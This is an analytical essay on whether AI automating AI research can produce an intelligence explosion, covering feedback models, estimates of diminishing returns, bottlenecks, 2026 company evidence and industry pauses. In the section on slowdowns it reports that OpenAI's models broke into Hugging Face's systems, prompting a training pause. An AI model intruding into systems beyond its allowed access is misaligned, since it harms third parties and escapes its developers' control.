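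AI research seems to meet diminishing returns. Luis Garicano and Alex Imas found that each unit of AI progress has taken more resources than the last, even as progress accelerated, and they conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find (summarised in Noahpinion, *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*).

### The feedback condition

People did the research that made chips denser. If AI does AI research, each improvement also supplies more research, which could offset the growing difficulty. Let A be the efficiency of AI software and R the total research done so far, and suppose that

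A = R^r

1. Doubling A requires R to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before.

2. If AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, doubling A also doubles the speed of research.

3. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last.

| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Example, in months |
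|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 12, 24, 48, 96 |

If r is above 1, growth is hyperbolic. In the first row, infinitely many doublings would occur within about 41 months, so a limit not included in the formula would have to stop the growth. If r is below 1, progress slows but never reaches a ceiling.

### Estimates of r

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) estimates r from two growth rates. When both are steady, r is the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of research effort. The paper assumes that research effort, which combines staff and compute, triples each year, and it uses the same rate for efficiency, so r is ln 3/ln 3 = 1, exactly on the boundary.

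Other estimates of algorithmic progress give very different values of r, assuming research effort triples each year. Pretraining here means a model's initial training on large amounts of text.

| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth per year | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models | 1.5-fold | 0.4 |
| Pretraining at the frontier | 2.5-fold | 0.8 |
| Pretraining, the value they use | 3-fold | 1.0 |
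| All stages of development, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 1.1 |
| All stages of development, higher estimate | 10-fold | 2.1 |

The growth of research effort is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute running internal coding models grew 100-fold in six months. They exclude this growth because nobody outside the company knows how much of the budget it represents. If it were 10% of the budget and efficiency kept tripling each year, r over that period would be about 0.6, though some of the benefit may come later.

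By the same measure, r for computer chips is about 5, because density doubled every two years while the number of researchers grew by only about 7% a year. So r can be well above 1 even when ideas are becoming much harder to find. Progress in chips didn't set off a runaway acceleration, because people still had to design each new generation.

### How much better AI speeds up research

The simple model assumes that doubling software efficiency doubles the speed of research, which is far from certain. Cunningham and colleagues therefore estimate this link separately, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. They estimate that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. If r is 1, progress sustains itself when each point raises research productivity by at least 15%, because a gain of 4.5 points then doubles productivity.

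One estimate of the actual productivity gain from AI, based on engineers' reports of how much it helps them, is about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. At that rate, a doubling of efficiency makes research about 1.5 times as productive, but the next doubling needs twice as much research and so takes a third longer. On this estimate, the feedback loop between efficiency gains and faster research isn't yet self-sustaining, but it has been getting stronger.

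Progress can continue even below the threshold. The following table shows what would happen if software efficiency had been tripling each year and then staff and compute suddenly stopped growing. It assumes that r stays at 1.

| Effect of doubled efficiency on research productivity | Months taken by the next four doublings |
|---|---|
| None | 11, 22, 44, 87 |
| 1.5-fold, close to the current estimate | 9, 12, 16, 21 |
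| 2-fold, the threshold | 8, 8, 8, 8 |
| 3-fold | 6, 4, 3, 2 |

At the loop's estimated strength, four doublings take just under five years instead of almost fourteen, so the loop greatly delays a slowdown even though it can't sustain itself.

The conclusion that AI is below the threshold depends heavily on r. With tenfold algorithmic progress and an r of 2.1, the same 9% would be enough for each doubling to come faster than the last. But tenfold progress fits poorly with the other figures. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, it implies that the index should rise by about 25 points a year, while threefold progress implies about 18. The actual rise is roughly 15.

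Ramez Naam estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply that it would have to be only 1.7 times stronger. Both calculations rest on scarce data, and Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

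### Bottlenecks in the loop

Researchers need experiments to test their ideas, and experiments use chips that AI can't create by thinking faster. Suppose that AI can speed up the work that takes half of a project's time, and the other half is spent waiting for experiments. If AI does its half ten times faster, the project takes 55% as long, so research is 1.8 times as fast. Even if AI did its half instantly, research would only be twice as fast. Each improvement in AI therefore helps less than the last, and a loop that starts above the threshold can fall below it.

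More efficient software eases a shortage of compute by letting the same chips run more experiments, but useful experiments may need to grow along with the models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an inconclusive attempt to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a lack of compute.

People can also be a bottleneck, and The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become one at Anthropic. AI may also improve only some parts of the software. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already works at 50% efficiency, AI can at most double its speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect such limits to produce growth spurts, in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows until AI can improve the remaining parts.

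Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare today's research agents to a robot that picks the low apples and leaves the high ones to people. One test of this uses the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. According to The Decoder, 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster, and each 1% gain took roughly 16 hours of human work. METR let six AI models continue from the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 of compute, and they made only small contributions. Newer models may do better, but the result shows why early successes by research agents are hard to extrapolate, since some of those successes use up easy gains.

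Running more copies of AI systems might help offset diminishing returns in AI research. Geoffrey Hinton, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others argue in a paper that fully automating this research could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to the few thousand who now develop frontier models. They also accept that limited hardware, incomplete automation or diminishing returns could prevent an intelligence explosion, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026).

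In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam doubts that a large number of agents would be enough on its own. In the experiments he reviews, extra agents solve many problems sooner but do little to help solve harder ones. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, takes the opposite view. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where models recently went from useless to outstanding by very persistently pursuing easy gains that people had missed. If Patel is right, AI research has far more easy gains left than researchers assume.

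### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

Anthropic measures how much of its AI research its Claude models do, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). The company bases its ratings on Slack messages and other internal records. At AL4, Claude completes most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and none of the work reached AL5, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*.

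In an OpenAI chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, the median researcher's spending on AI similarly rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August.

Both companies produced their own figures, which measure how much they use AI rather than how much they gain from it. A company could use AI for a quarter of its research without speeding up at all if that quarter was never the bottleneck. A better test is whether its models improve faster than before.

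On that test, estimates for Anthropic have risen through the autumn. Mowshowitz lists speed-ups from two Anthropic technical reports, at least 1.5 times in the report on Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 times in the one on Haiku 5.5. In its November assessment, METR drew its own conclusions from Anthropic's data and found a speed-up of 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes models Anthropic had not yet released.

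METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, and guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the size of the acceleration is less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other developers are included. The index also covers mainly tasks with answers that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would exaggerate the acceleration.

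In informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. Even if they were accurate, a 12-fold gain on about half the work and none on the rest would make the whole company only 1.9 times as fast, because the rest would be a serious bottleneck.

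METR's result weakens one of Naam's arguments, made in September before this evidence was public, that progress showed no sign of accelerating. The result doesn't settle whether the loop can sustain itself, because progress would have to keep speeding up with staff and compute held constant, and Anthropic's spending on compute has been growing about fourfold a year. METR's assessment also isn't fully independent of the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, since Cunningham works at METR.

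Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal of key evidence from METR's assessment, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could help others go faster. He agreed that AI is speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Anthropic plans to publish its own analysis within weeks.

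Many forecasters nevertheless brought their dates forward after the assessment. Mowshowitz thinks they should have done so months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he argues that METR mostly confirmed what the companies had already claimed about their internal progress.

### What could flatten the curve

METR tentatively found no major obstacle to progress at Anthropic over the next 12 months. Its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment, and Infobae reports that METR has little confidence in the conclusion. Anthropic also considers a stall unlikely because it sees no sign that progress is flattening. This is weak evidence, since an S-curve far below its ceiling looks like an exponential.

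A shortage of chips or electricity is the easiest cause of a slowdown to model. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022, according to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. Cunningham and colleagues warn that power, capital or the size of the economy may limit further growth. On their figures, if training compute grew only 2.5-fold a year instead of fivefold, the capability index would rise by about 13 points a year instead of 18. If training compute stopped growing, the yearly gain would fall to about seven points, and then further as researchers ran short of chips for experiments.

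A lack of data could limit some abilities more than others. An AI model can practise writing faster code inside a data centre because a computer can check the result. *Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence* argues that general ability needs real-world problems, which AI can encounter only through slow and expensive use outside the laboratory. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by separating the narrow abilities that improve AI research from the broad ones that raise economic output. Scores in programming and mathematics could then accelerate while usefulness elsewhere levels off.

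Money could run out sooner than chips or data. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but investors still pay for most of their research and development. If a company covers a third of its research budget from revenue and its investors withdraw, it has to cut the budget by two thirds. At threefold growth, its revenue would take a year to restore the budget. A loss of investor confidence would therefore delay research rather than limit it permanently, unless weaker research also slowed revenue growth.

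Companies can also choose to slow down. OpenAI paused some training after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (Ghaffary, *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*). The pause lasted two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in its riskier reinforcement learning.

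A two-week pause hardly affects a trend. If time horizons double every four months, the pause leaves them about 8% shorter than they would have been, which is far less than METR's measurement error. The period over which METR found an acceleration at Anthropic includes the company's own pause.

A longer halt would matter more. In late September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a voluntary slowdown across the industry. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI support the call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump oppose it. Hinton and his co-authors want governments to be able to limit how fast capabilities grow.

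A formula for diminishing returns includes none of this, and a forecaster can't infer it from past scores. An S-curve fitted during a long pause in training would show a ceiling that would disappear once training resumed.
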